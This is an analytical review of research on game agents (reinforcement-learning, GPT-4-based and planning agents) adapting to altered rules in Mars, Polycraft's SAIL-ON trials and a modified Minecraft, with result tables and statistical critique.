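Random changes can easily make a game impossible. If chopping a tree requires a wooden pickaxe and trees are the only source of wood, the agent can never get either. Tang and colleagues search the technology tree for such deadlocks and check that every item has at least one source. A separate program checks that the agent can reach each resource, since an agent can't get to a stone surrounded by diamonds if it can neither walk over diamonds nor mine them yet. They also simulate unlocking all the achievements to make sure that materials don't run out. Finally, they pair each new danger with a remedy, so if cows cause injuries, something else restores health.

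Tang and colleagues chose seven worlds for their experiments: three with one group of rules changed, three with two groups changed and one with all three changed. Skilled Crafter players earned rewards of 16 to 18 in these worlds after five episodes of practice. These rewards show that people can learn most of what the worlds require, but they don't confirm that all 22 achievements are possible. Tang and colleagues don't report how many players took part or how they did in each world.

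Mars ranks terrain changes as the easiest and dependency changes as the hardest, probably because dependency changes give an agent more possible rules to consider. An agent can learn whether lava is safe by stepping on it once, though at some risk. In the most confusing type of dependency change, the generator shuffles six items among six kinds of block and draws the tool for each block from five options. Before the solvability checks, that allows 6! × 5⁶, or about 11 million, combinations. The agent can learn about one block at a time, but some experiments depend on earlier successes. For example, it must make an iron pickaxe before it can discover that the pickaxe cuts down trees.

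### DreamerV3, frozen and retrained

Tang and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning agents, DreamerV3 and PPO, and four agents based on GPT-4. They trained DreamerV3 and PPO from scratch in each world for a million steps, so their main comparison is a retraining test. They report a frozen test in an appendix, in which a DreamerV3 agent trained only in ordinary Crafter played the changed worlds. The table gives rewards averaged over 20 episodes for the main reinforcement-learning results and over nine for the GPT-4 agents.

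| World | PPO, retrained | DreamerV3, retrained | DreamerV3, frozen | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill Library | IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 1.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | −0.1 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Survival | −0.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Dependencies | 2.1 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Terrain and survival | 0.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
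| Terrain and dependencies | −0.7 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Survival and dependencies | −0.6 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

PPO barely learned the ordinary game, so its results in the other worlds are not very informative. The two DreamerV3 columns are much more useful because they separate the difficulty of a world from the difficulty of entering it after training on the ordinary game. When DreamerV3 trained inside the changed worlds, the dependency world was about as hard as the terrain and survival worlds. The frozen agent did much worse in the dependency world than in the other two. The designers' ranking therefore seems to hold mainly for agents that already know the ordinary game, although one world of each kind is a small sample.

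The frozen agent's poor results could come from habit, because its policy had learned to hit trees for wood. They could also come from unfamiliar images. In the terrain world, which keeps the ordinary recipes and creatures and changes only the layout, the frozen agent's reward fell by more than half. Even in the dependency world, an agent that hits a stone by chance will be holding a diamond but no pickaxe, which it would not have seen in training.

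Total rewards are not enough to tell these explanations apart. It would help to record what the frozen agent does at its first tree in the dependency world, where hitting the trunk by hand accomplishes nothing. If it keeps hitting the tree for hundreds of steps, that would suggest habit, or at least an inability to learn from failure. It would also help to compare the frozen agent with one that acts at random. If the random agent earned more, the old training would be harmful.

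### What GPT-4 already believed

GPT-4 received a written description of the screen instead of an image. It was warned in its prompts that some game mechanics differed from those in Minecraft, so its failures cannot be due to a lack of warning. ReAct, the simplest of the four GPT-4 agents, alternates written reasoning with single actions. Reflexion adds written reviews of past play. Skill Library, a simpler agent related to Voyager, divides tasks into subgoals and saves plans that succeed.

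Tang and colleagues checked GPT-4's prior knowledge with 72 multiple-choice questions about ordinary Crafter, and it answered 81% correctly. Adding the ordinary rules to ReAct's prompt made almost no difference in the ordinary game, but it reduced the average reward in the dependency world from 5.0 to 1.8. Emphasizing the old rules evidently made the new ones harder to follow.

They then supplied the correct rules. In the world with changed survival and dependency rules, ReAct's reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the rules. In the ordinary game, with that game's rules in its prompt, it earned 7.9. The remaining gap is probably because GPT-4 had trouble acting on rules that contradicted what it expected. It is less likely that the changed world is harder, because a retrained DreamerV3 did almost as well there as in ordinary Crafter (9.6 against 11.5).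 An experimenter could test this by replacing "tree" and "stone" with meaningless labels, much as Yu and Lu did with ADAM's action names. If GPT-4 then did better with the same rules, the familiar words would be part of the problem.

Skill Library's reward fell furthest, from 8.0 to 1.5, when only the dependencies changed. One of its saved plans for collecting wood was to mine a tree, although wood in that world comes from grass. Tang and colleagues infer that the agent had accidentally hit some grass while carrying out the plan, obtained wood and saved the plan as a success. It would then reuse the plan without having learned that the wood came from grass.

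### Writing down the new rules

To address this, Tang and colleagues added a step called Induction from Reflection (IfR) to Skill Library. Whenever a subgoal succeeds, fails or runs out of time, GPT-4 reviews the recent actions and observations and writes down a possible rule, such as "the stone block cannot be mined by hand". The rule goes into a library that the agent consults when it chooses tasks, makes plans and acts. Like Skill Library, IfR had five episodes to learn.

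In the dependency world, IfR raised Skill Library's reward from 1.5 to 5.6. Across all seven changed worlds, the average rose from 4.2 to 5.5. The gain over plain ReAct was smaller, since ReAct averaged 4.6 without any learning episodes. In the dependency world, IfR and ReAct differed by 0.6, which could easily be chance over nine episodes. IfR may mostly have offset the harm from saving misleading plans.

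IfR's rules were also incomplete. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the rule library with the true rules. At best, 68% of IfR's rules were correct, and they covered 28% of the true ones. Prior knowledge interfered with both exploration and rule-writing. Without an iron pickaxe, the agent did not try to mine diamonds, so it rarely saw that they yield coal. When it mined one by accident and received coal, GPT-4 still recorded that interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond.

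Knowing the correct rule did not always help. In one episode, GPT-4 noted that a table requires two diamonds, then made a new plan to collect more wood and place the table. The goal and the recorded rule were both correct, but the plan still followed the rules of the ordinary game. A planner with an outdated recipe would have acted the same way, so an experimenter who saw only the actions would have attributed the failure to missing knowledge.

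### Code that can veto an action

Later systems enforce the rules a language model has written instead of relying on the model to follow them. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2025) describes an agent that turns its rules into short programs. The language model proposes an action and predicts whether it will work, and the programs check the prediction. If a rule requires a table nearby and there is none, the program overrides a prediction of success, returns an explanation and lets the model choose again.

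The agent used only 5,600 steps of play, compared with a million for DreamerV3, and earned an average reward of 6.7 in the changed worlds. Its reward was highest in the survival world, at 13.8, but fell to 6.4 with changed dependencies and 1.3 with all three groups changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit specific mechanics better than complex combinations. The rules also predict only whether an action will succeed. That is usually enough in ordinary Crafter, but not in the dependency world, where mining a stone succeeds but produces a diamond.

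*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest published tests on Mars. Its agent, also named OntoAct, also checks proposed actions against learned conditions. Before the test, it extracts these conditions from 200 recorded steps of play in each world, and it does not revise them during the test. The researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and ran five episodes per world.

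| World | ReAct, Terra | OntoAct, Luna | OntoAct, Luna with reasoning | OntoAct, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 10.1 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Terrain | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Survival | 8.1 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| Dependencies | 6.7 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Terrain and dependencies | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Survival and dependencies | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
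| All three | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

ReAct earned about 2.4 points more with Terra than with GPT-4, both in the ordinary game and on average in the changed worlds. The newer model plays better, but this comparison gives no sign that it is especially good at adapting. OntoAct with Terra came close to the skilled players' range in the survival world. When all three groups were changed, the best result in Lee and colleagues' tests was 3.1, for IfR with Terra. No one appears to have published Mars results for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is too early to treat 3.1 as a limit of language models.

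The most puzzling result is OntoAct's in the dependency world, where turning on Luna's reasoning cut the reward from 11.3 to 5.7. Each model setting learned its own rules, and Luna without reasoning did so only 14 times across the seven changed worlds, or about twice per world. With so few sets of rules, one unusually good or bad set could account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues would need to repeat the rule-learning stage more times to test this.

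They also examined whether agents follow the rules they have learned, using material requirements that both OntoAct and IfR had stored correctly. IfR broke these requirements in 20 of 107 crafting and placing commands. Luna's first proposals within OntoAct broke them in 70 of 245 cases, and the checker stopped all 70. Nineteen of IfR's 20 violations were steps in a plan it had already made, so it may have failed to check its inventory before continuing rather than fallen back on the original game's rules. Counting the same errors in ordinary Crafter would show how many are related to the changed rules.

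Rules that OntoAct had not learned caused more trouble. It issued 781 crafting and placing commands, 363 of them without the necessary materials, and in all 363 cases it had not learned which materials the action required. *One Life to Learn* (2025) offers a more systematic way to infer a game's rules from a short period of unguided play, and its method outperformed a strong baseline in 16 of 23 test scenarios. However, the scenarios came from a reimplementation of Crafter, not from Mars, so they do not test whether the method can overcome false expectations.

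### From the grid to the full game

These experiments are easier to run in Crafter than in Minecraft. According to *CrafterDojo* (2025), Crafter keeps the long-term planning of Minecraft but removes much of the work of seeing and moving, and researchers can modify it with far less engineering. The conflict between old knowledge and new rules should also occur in Minecraft, and may even be stronger there, because language models are trained on so much text about the ordinary game.

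The frozen DreamerV3 result is a reasonable guide to how a DreamerV3 policy trained in Minecraft would fare, because that policy also uses ready-made crafting actions. It is a poorer guide to VPT, which drags items around a grid with the mouse. Crafter has no crafting grid or recipe book, so it cannot show whether an agent would repeat an old pattern of mouse movements or look up the new recipe.

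Failures are also easier to interpret in Crafter. An agent there can test with one action whether it can break a block by hand. In Minecraft, VPT has to hold down the attack button, and if it gets nothing, it may have let go too early. A Minecraft agent, or an experimenter watching it, could therefore mistake a control error for evidence about a rule.

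## Polycraft: rule changes introduced without warning

In Polycraft, a modified version of full Minecraft, an agent starts in a game that it can already win, and after some episodes a rule changes without warning. In Mars, by contrast, each world keeps the same rules throughout, and GPT-4's prompts included a warning that some of them would be unfamiliar.

The Polycraft tests were part of SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as a situation that violates assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. DARPA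 objected to researchers inventing the changes that their own agents must handle, so it paid some teams to build games that could change and others to build the agents.

### A pogo stick in about 60 actions

*Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (Goss, Steininger and colleagues, 2023) describes the platform that one of these teams built at the University of Texas at Dallas. An agent sends one text command per tick, such as "break block", "craft" or "teleport to". It can request a screenshot, a text description of its inventory and the objects around it, or a list of all current recipes.

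The task is to make a pogo stick. In the basic version, the agent stands in a 30-by-30-block field with five trees and a crafting table. It chops trees, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and makes a tree tap. It then places the tap against a remaining tree, collects rubber, and combines it with more planks and sticks. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) estimate in *NovelCraft* that the whole plan takes roughly 60 actions. Later versions add more rooms, diamonds, platinum, traders and a rival that competes for the same materials.

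### Fifty episodes and one change

*OpenMIND* (Musliner, Pelican and colleagues) describes a SAIL-ON trial as a series of games during which someone may push a "Red Button" to change the game without telling the agent. The change lasts until the end of the trial. The agent should report it and keep doing its task. It starts the next trial without anything it learned in this one.

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, gives the most detailed results. Agent builders at Tufts University wrote it with the Polycraft team. Each trial had 50 episodes. The first 5 to 20 were ordinary, and the rest all contained the same change. The researchers tested 288 changes in three trials each. The agent's developers knew 216 of the changes, and a separate evaluation team kept the other 72 secret.

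The agent can revise its knowledge during a trial, so this is not a frozen test, although the first changed episode comes close to one. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) built another agent for the pogo-stick task. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, they justify the limit of one change per trial by comparing it to fault diagnosis. Two faults at once are much harder to diagnose than one, and much rarer if parts fail independently.

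Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, list the SAIL-ON programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The programme's teams also graded changes as easy, medium or hard, based on how difficult they are to adapt to rather than to notice.

### A planner that repairs its model

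Goel and colleagues' basic agent is a planner with a written model of the game. The model lists each action's preconditions, which must be true before the agent can act, and its effects. For example, collecting rubber requires a tree tap next to a tree and adds rubber to the inventory. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that produces a pogo stick.

After each action, the agent compares the result with its model's prediction. If a precondition is false, it corrects its record of the world and makes a new plan. If an action has unexpected effects, it updates that action's effects in its model and plans again. If an action has no effect, the agent may repeat it, try related actions, or look for a missing precondition, such as holding a newly discovered object. XENON, which plans with a language model, also revises its beliefs after failures.

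When the other repairs fail, a hybrid version starts a reinforcement learner, which is rewarded for reaching a state from which the planner can finish the task. A third version also has a network that predicts how the traders and the rival normally behave, so that the agent can report unusual behaviour.

| Measure | Definition | Planner | Planner and learner | Planner, learner and behaviour network |
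|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it happens and never before | 83.3% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| False positives | share of trials in which it reports a change too early | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Missed episodes | average number of changed episodes before the report, in correctly detected trials | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Goal achieved | share of changed episodes in which it makes the pogo stick | 64.4% | 66.6% | 61.9% |
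| Reaction performance | its average score after the change, divided by a standard planner's average score before it | 73.5% | 74.2% | 68.1% |

An episode's score is a reward for the pogo stick minus the cost of every action, or zero if the agent fails.

The learner raised the success rate by only two percentage points, and Goel and colleagues ran each version once, so the gain could be due to chance. The learner helped more with four changes in a simpler grid game, where the planner alone succeeded in 0% to 5% of episodes and the hybrid in 10% to 59%. But Goel and colleagues chose those changes because no other part of the agent could handle them.

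The version that detected the most changes also made the fewest pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner disturbs the other characters when it explores, and that the behaviour network then flags their reactions as a new change, which makes the agent explore even more.

It is also unclear how much of the planner's 64% is due to adaptation, because the old plan still works after some changes. The evaluators also ran a standard planner that does not adapt. They report that its scores fell significantly after the changes, but do not give the size of the drop, which is needed to work out how much the repairs added.

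The results for each kind of change are more informative than the averages.

| Kind of change | Example | Correct detection, planner | Goal achieved, planner | Goal achieved, planner and learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | fences block access to trees | 96% | 83% | 82% |
| Attribute | a new kind of tree gives no rubber | 87% | 59% | 61% |
| Representation | item names are partly scrambled | 85% | 67% | 69% |
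| Actor | a thief steals from the inventory | 92% | 53% | 55% |
| Action | the rival trades in place of the traders | 61% | 94% | 97% |
| Relation | traders appear in different areas | 96% | 48% | 49% |
| Interaction | traders are sometimes busy | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| Environment | wind pushes the player around | 92% | 41% | 41% |
| Goal | the rival seeks different materials | 70% | 81% | 87% |
| Event | trees rot and regrow | 77% | 49% | 57% |

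Detection and successful adaptation often did not occur together. The planner detected changed relations in 96% of trials but made the pogo stick in only 48% of the changed episodes. When actions changed, it detected far fewer of the changes but nearly always made the pogo stick.

In one of the goal changes, an agent can succeed without adapting. The rival begins to mine diamonds first, which leaves none for an agent that arrives late. The basic planner never detected this change, but it did well because its usual plan also happened to start with the diamonds. An observer who saw only its success rate might think it had adapted to the rival.

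### Birches without rubber

One attribute change adds birches, which provide wood but no rubber, among the familiar oaks. In the ordinary game, any tree can provide either, so the agent can chop the nearest trees and tap one that is left. If it does the same after the change, it may chop all the oaks and lose its only source of rubber. It therefore has to save an oak for the tap and chop other trees for wood.

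The basic planner's success depended on which tree it chose for the tap. The old plan worked if it chose an oak, but with a birch, collecting rubber had no effect and the planner began trying repairs. It never tried collecting rubber from an oak instead. To keep the search short, its designers had allowed it to vary only actions that involve a single object, and collecting rubber involves both a tap and a tree. After trying its other repairs, the planner gave up.

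The hybrid surprised its designers by chopping down every birch. The planner then had only oaks to choose from, so its old plan worked again. The agent changed its behaviour in a way that restored the outcome, which is more than repeating a practised routine. However, it did not need to learn that birches give no rubber, because it was rewarded for reaching any state from which the planner could succeed, and removing the birches achieved that. This solution would backfire in a game where the agent needed a birch later. Goel and colleagues warn that a learner exploring with irreversible actions could destroy every possible solution.

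The agent can also find a repair by chance. In another attribute change, it has to break the tree tap to get the rubber. The planner usually gave up here too, but occasionally the rival chopped down the tapped tree before the agent had collected anything. The agent then broke the tap to move it to another tree, unexpectedly received rubber, and added this effect to its model, so it could later get rubber this way on purpose.

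### Planner and learned policy in the same game

Most of the Polycraft results come from planners, so they provide little evidence about learned policies, whose goals are harder to establish. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared a learned policy with a hybrid agent in a grid game, using a simplified pogo-stick task of 13 steps. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning for 4 million time steps, until it succeeded every time. The hybrid follows a plan and trains a learner when an action fails.

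They defined five measures. The first is the success rate before the change, which was 100% for both agents. Novelty impact is the drop in success rate after the change, before any further training. Time to adapt is how much training the agent then needs to meet a set standard, and final performance is its success rate at that point. Post-adaptation efficiency compares the agent's average time to finish the task before the change and after adapting. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and a positive number in its last two columns means the agent became slower.

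| Change | Drop in success, hybrid | Drop, policy | Steps to adapt, hybrid | Steps to adapt, policy | Extra steps per task, hybrid | Extra steps, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaking a tree requires an axe | 69 points | 100 | 68,000 | 114,000 | 117 | 63 |
| trading requires a gap of one square | 50 | 94 | 96,000 | 351,000 | 123 | 89 |
| fences surround the oak logs | 41 | 100 | 66,000 | 702,000 | 169 | 91 |
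| the crafting table is on fire | 100 | 100 | 252,000 | 127,000 | 143 | 103 |
| a chest holds every ingredient | – | 1 | – | 24,000 (fixed) | – | −3.5 |

After adapting, both agents succeeded at least 92% of the time. The hybrid usually needed less training, probably because it had to learn only the part of the task that had failed. Goel, Wei and colleagues state that hybrids adapted faster to every change, but by their own figures the policy adapted to the burning table in about half as many steps. Once retrained, the policy also lost less time than the hybrid.

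The chest serves as a control for the learned policy. Like the harmful changes, it added something unfamiliar to the game, and the experimenters had to expand the policy's inputs and list of actions to accommodate it, yet success fell by only one point. The near-total failures under the other changes are therefore probably due to the new rules and not just to unfamiliar inputs. The published measures do not include what the policy did after its first failed attempt, so these failures could reflect either habit or a lack of knowledge.

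The hybrid ignored the chest because it starts learning only when an action fails, and its old plan still worked. It had an explicit goal, so keeping to the longer route only resembled habit. The learned policy also gained little from the chest. Using the chest takes about four actions instead of 13, so an average saving of 3.5 steps suggests that the policy used it only some of the time.

### Detecting a change from images and text

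An agent that cannot detect a change has no reason to alter its routine, so continuing the routine is weak evidence that it acts out of habit. Feeney and colleagues used recordings of an agent making pogo sticks to measure how well programs can detect changes. Their NovelCraft dataset pairs each screenshot with a text description of the game.

Feeney and colleagues' image detector is a network that compresses small patches of a picture and then reconstructs them. They trained it only on ordinary scenes, so a poor reconstruction suggests something unfamiliar. Their text detector predicts the current numbers in the description, such as positions, from the five previous frames, and treats a large error as a sign of change. They removed the names of new objects from the text, because a name that had never appeared before would have made detection trivial.

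They tested these detectors on four changes that affect play: fences, a more productive kind of tree, a helpful supplier and a thief. AUROC, their overall measure, is the probability that a detector gives a changed episode a higher novelty score than an ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. For the other two columns, they set each of the three detectors to flag 95% of changed episodes, so all have a true positive rate of 95%. The true negative rate is the share of ordinary episodes that a detector leaves unflagged, and the delay is the number of frames before it flags a change.

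| Detector | AUROC | True negative rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| images | 81.6% | 31% | 5.3 frames |
| text | 81.5% | 12% | 10.2 frames |
| both | 85.2% | 34% | 6.9 frames |

The detector that combined images and text worked best overall, but it still raised a false alarm in two-thirds of ordinary episodes. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 89%. Flagging every episode would have given a precision of about 85%, because the reported rates imply that roughly that share of the test episodes contained a change.

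The Polycraft trials have a similar weakness. Musliner and colleagues found that false alarms helped their agent's detection score, because most trials contain a change and a random alarm often falls after it. Suppose that an agent raises an alarm at random in 3% of episodes, in a trial with 12 ordinary episodes and 38 changed ones. The probability that its first alarm counts as a correct detection is

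$$0.97^{12}\times(1-0.97^{38})\approx 0.48$$

When Goel and colleagues let their agent report only what it detected from images, it detected changes correctly in 57% of trials and gave false positives in 34%. The detection rate is not far above chance. The delay is better evidence that the detector worked, because the agent missed an average of 3.4 changed episodes before a correct report, while the random agent would miss about 15.

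### After the old plan fails

The SAIL-ON format is useful for studying agents' goals because it breaks a working solution, and researchers can then observe whether the agent repeats the old step or looks for another way to get the pogo stick. Because the change lasts for at least 30 episodes, they can also see whether an agent that has found a new solution returns to the old one in the next episode. Polycraft logs every action, so researchers could count how often an agent repeats a failed step before trying something else. Goel and colleagues instead report mainly success and detection rates, and describe a few episodes in detail.

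We know the planners have a goal because their designers wrote it in. Goel and colleagues' planner had the goal of making a pogo stick, and it still failed in more than a third of the changed episodes. A similar failure rate in a learned policy would therefore be weak evidence that the policy lacked the goal.

SAIL-ON did not test what happens when the agent's own goal loses its value. The "goal" changes concern the rival, and Musliner and colleagues state that "New goals are not the novelties". They come closest to testing value with an axe, which reduces the effort of chopping trees but takes more effort to craft than it can save in a single game. The agent should therefore use an axe if it has one, but ignore the recipe if it has only the recipe. An agent that crafts the axe anyway may be responding to its novelty without weighing its value. As with the wooden pickaxe, giving a learned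 policy the finished item at the start would be a more direct test.

Text observations also make the task easier than it would be for an agent that sees only the screen, because the planner receives the names of objects and can request the new recipe after a change. Failures are therefore less likely to come from poor perception, but success does not show that the agent could have recognised the change in an image.

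Polycraft is also turn-based, and a single command can craft an item or move the agent across the field. Its results, like those from Mars, therefore apply less well to VPT than to agents that choose high-level actions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) addresses unexpected changes for one such group, agents that work through a command line.

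## Changed recipes in the full game: ADAM and Voyager

The Polycraft planners started with a written model of the game that was correct until a rule changed. An agent that plans with a language model may be wrong from its first step in an altered game, because it learned its recipes from text about ordinary Minecraft. Yu and Lu tested this in the full commercial game, version 1.19. They removed some dependencies from the technology tree and added others, so that GPT-4's knowledge of crafting was no longer correct. They compared ADAM, their own agent, with Voyager and three simpler agents, all five using the same early-2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

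### Removing one item at a time

ADAM has 41 ready-made actions, such as gathering logs or crafting a stone axe, but identifies each one to GPT-4 only by a letter. At first the agent can only gather logs, and new items unlock further actions.

To study an action, ADAM starts a new game holding every item it has encountered so far. It performs the action, records which items disappeared and which appeared, and repeats this a few times. From these records, GPT-4 guesses the action's causes (the items the agent must hold beforehand) and its effects (the items it gains).

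ADAM then checks the guess by starting a game with only the supposed causes. If the effect never appears, GPT-4 guesses again. This check is necessary because the next stage can remove a wrong cause but cannot add a missing one. If the effect does appear, ADAM takes away one cause at a time and repeats the action. If the effect appears even once without an item, ADAM deletes the arrow from that item to the effect. Otherwise, the item stays in the causal graph.

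Yu and Lu illustrate this with planks. When logs disappear and planks appear, GPT-4 wrongly infers that the action needs both a log and a crafting table. An example in the prompt encourages this mistake by stating that crafting requires a table. When ADAM tries the action without the log, it gets no planks, so it keeps the arrow from log to planks. It still gets planks without the table, so it deletes the arrow from table to planks.

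The same procedure could correct a false belief about the wooden pickaxe made with dirt. If GPT-4 relies on memory and guesses planks, sticks and a table, the first check produces no pickaxe. The records show dirt disappearing, so its next guess might be planks, dirt, a table and sticks. YuShu's *Initial commit*, the first public release of ADAM's code, tries each check up to twice by default. ADAM would need eight runs to test the new guess: one to confirm that the four items are enough, two failed runs each without planks, without dirt and without the table, and one successful run without sticks.

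One success without an item proves that the action doesn't need it. ADAM keeps an item after two failures, but it can be wrong, because actions also fail for other reasons. If mining fails by chance 30% of the time, ADAM will keep an unnecessary item in 0.3², or 9%, of cases. Collecting actions are the most prone to chance failures, but ADAM still learned them up to 4.4 times as fast with the removal tests as without.

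GPT-4 Turbo's guesses needed little correction. In the changed game, they contained an average of 0.1 wrong or unnecessary items, compared with 0.0 in the ordinary game. After the removal tests, ADAM had the right answer in all 35 cases in both games. Prior knowledge made more difference to Llama-2-70B, a weaker model. Yu and Lu fine-tuned a copy of it on questions about ordinary recipes. In the ordinary game, the copy succeeded in 27 of 35 cases and the original in 23. In the changed game, the copy succeeded in 15 and the original in 16, so the extra knowledge no longer helped.

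### Before and after the change

Each agent had three trials of up to 200 steps in each version of the game. The table gives the average number of steps needed to obtain each item, with the number of successful trials in brackets. The arrow separates results in the ordinary game from those in the changed one.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 51 (2) → 91 (2) | 96 (1) → 139 (1) | never | never |
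| Reflexion | 60 (3) → 76 (2) | 122 (2) → 120 (2) | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 49 (2) → 82 (2) | 103 (2) → 124 (1) | never | never |
| Voyager | 8 (3) → 95 (2) | 10 (3) → 152 (2) | 27 (3) → never | 113 (2) → never |
| Voyager Guided | 7 (3) → 108 (2) | 11 (3) → 176 (1) | 24 (3) → never | 75 (2) → never |
| ADAM | 23 (3) → 28 (3) | 33 (3) → 52 (3) | 53 (3) → 94 (3) | 68 (3) → 109 (2) |

Voyager normally sets its own tasks, aiming to discover as many different things as possible. Voyager Guided is the same agent with the test items added to its list of tasks. In the changed game, Voyager took about 12 times as long to make a wooden tool and 15 times as long to make a stone one. ADAM took 1.6 times as long to get a diamond.

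The averages appear to leave out failed trials, which makes the slowdowns look smaller than they were. If we count each failed trial as 200 steps, Voyager's average for a wooden tool rises from 95 to 130, and ADAM's average for a diamond rises from 109 to 139.

Comparing each agent with itself is safer than comparing it with the others, because their steps differ. A Voyager step runs code written by GPT-4, while an ADAM step is one ready-made action, such as the one in YuShu's *gatherWoodLog.js*, which finds a tree and collects 12 logs. Yu and Lu report that ADAM reaches a diamond 2.2 times as fast as the best alternative in the ordinary game, but that figure is for a version that runs several copies of the game at once and needs 34 steps. With one copy, ADAM needed 68 steps and Voyager Guided needed 75.

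The three simpler agents were ReAct and Reflexion, which had also played Mars, and AutoGPT, which divides a task into subtasks. Yu and Lu gave all three ADAM's method of running and recording actions, but not its removal tests. The three agents were slow in the ordinary game, but changing the recipes slowed them down much less than it slowed Voyager. In the changed game, Voyager took about as long as they did to make a wooden tool and slightly longer to make a stone one. It seems to have lost the advantage it normally gets from knowing Minecraft.

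### Three trials per condition

Voyager made an iron tool in all three ordinary trials and in none of the three changed ones. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the change made no difference. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six trials succeed, and only two of them put all the successes in one version of the game:

$$p=\frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}}=\frac{2}{20}=0.10$$

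This is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and no result could have been, because three trials per condition cannot produce a p-value below 0.10.

However, Voyager Guided had the same result, and chance is a poor explanation for Voyager's difficulties. With the two versions pooled, the agent made an iron tool in all six ordinary trials and in none of the six changed ones (*p* of about 0.002). Voyager also took 95 ± 33 steps to make its first wooden tool in the changed game, compared with 8 ± 2 in the ordinary one.

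The evidence about diamonds is much weaker. ADAM's drop from three successes to two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 1), and its lead over Voyager in the changed game, two diamonds to none, could also be chance (*p* = 0.40). All of these trials used a single altered technology tree, so running more of them would not show how the agents would perform with different recipes.

### Wrong messages and free materials

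ADAM and Voyager received different information, so the difference between them, even if real, does not measure only their ability to revise beliefs. When Voyager fails to craft something, the game interface sends it a message listing the missing ingredients, such as seven more iron ingots for an iron chestplate. Yu and Lu kept these messages in the changed game and acknowledge that the messages might not match the new recipes.

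If the messages described the old recipes, Voyager was worse off than an agent that merely remembered the wrong recipe. Suppose it has planks and dirt, the correct ingredients for the invented pickaxe, but receives a message to get two sticks. Collecting sticks is a reasonable response to that evidence. ADAM received no such messages and learned from its inventory, which always showed what had happened.

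An experimenter could measure the messages' effect by running Voyager in the changed game with the existing messages, with corrected ones, and with a message that reports only that crafting failed. If Voyager made an iron tool only with the corrected messages, it can use accurate information but cannot discover the recipe itself. If it also succeeded with the uninformative message, the existing messages were probably the main problem.

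ADAM's second advantage was that it could start its trial runs with items of its choice. Once it had found one diamond, it could start a new game with diamonds in its inventory and test a recipe in one step. Voyager had to gather its materials in the game, so every wrong guess could force it to make another trip. ADAM started the final task with an empty inventory, but by then it had learned the recipes.

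The ready-made actions also made ADAM's search easier. YuShu's code includes a separate action for each tool, so ADAM never has to decide what to put in the crafting grid. It only needs to have the right items in its inventory and choose the right letter. Trial runs begin with everything ADAM has encountered, so the ingredients are usually present, and ADAM can infer most of the recipe from which items disappear. It then mainly has to find out which tools and workstations the action needs but doesn't use up. This is much easier than searching through the millions of ways to fill a crafting grid.

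Free materials cannot explain all of ADAM's success, though. The three simpler agents ran actions the same way but never made an iron tool, even with the ordinary recipes. The removal tests are the most obvious difference between them and ADAM. A fairer comparison with Voyager would either make ADAM collect the materials for each experiment in one continuous world or let Voyager also start trial runs with chosen items.

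### An unchanged target

Voyager's collapse is better evidence that it depended on prior knowledge than that it lacked a goal. Changing the recipes did not change its instructions. Voyager Guided still had the test items on its task list, but in every trial it failed to make an iron tool. It was in much the same position as the planner with an outdated recipe.

Voyager also made a wooden tool in two of its three trials with changed recipes, and a stone tool in two. An agent that could only repeat the old recipes would presumably have failed wherever those recipes had changed. Voyager may have revised its beliefs about the recipes, or it may have tried enough variations to succeed by luck. The number of steps doesn't show which happened. It would help to know whether Voyager used the new recipe straight away when it next needed the same tool, or went back to the old ingredients.

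If Voyager made a wooden tool in about eight steps with the new recipes in its prompt, its earlier trouble came from a lack of knowledge. An experimenter could also give Voyager Guided a finished iron pickaxe, remove the iron tool from its task list and see whether it goes straight for a diamond.

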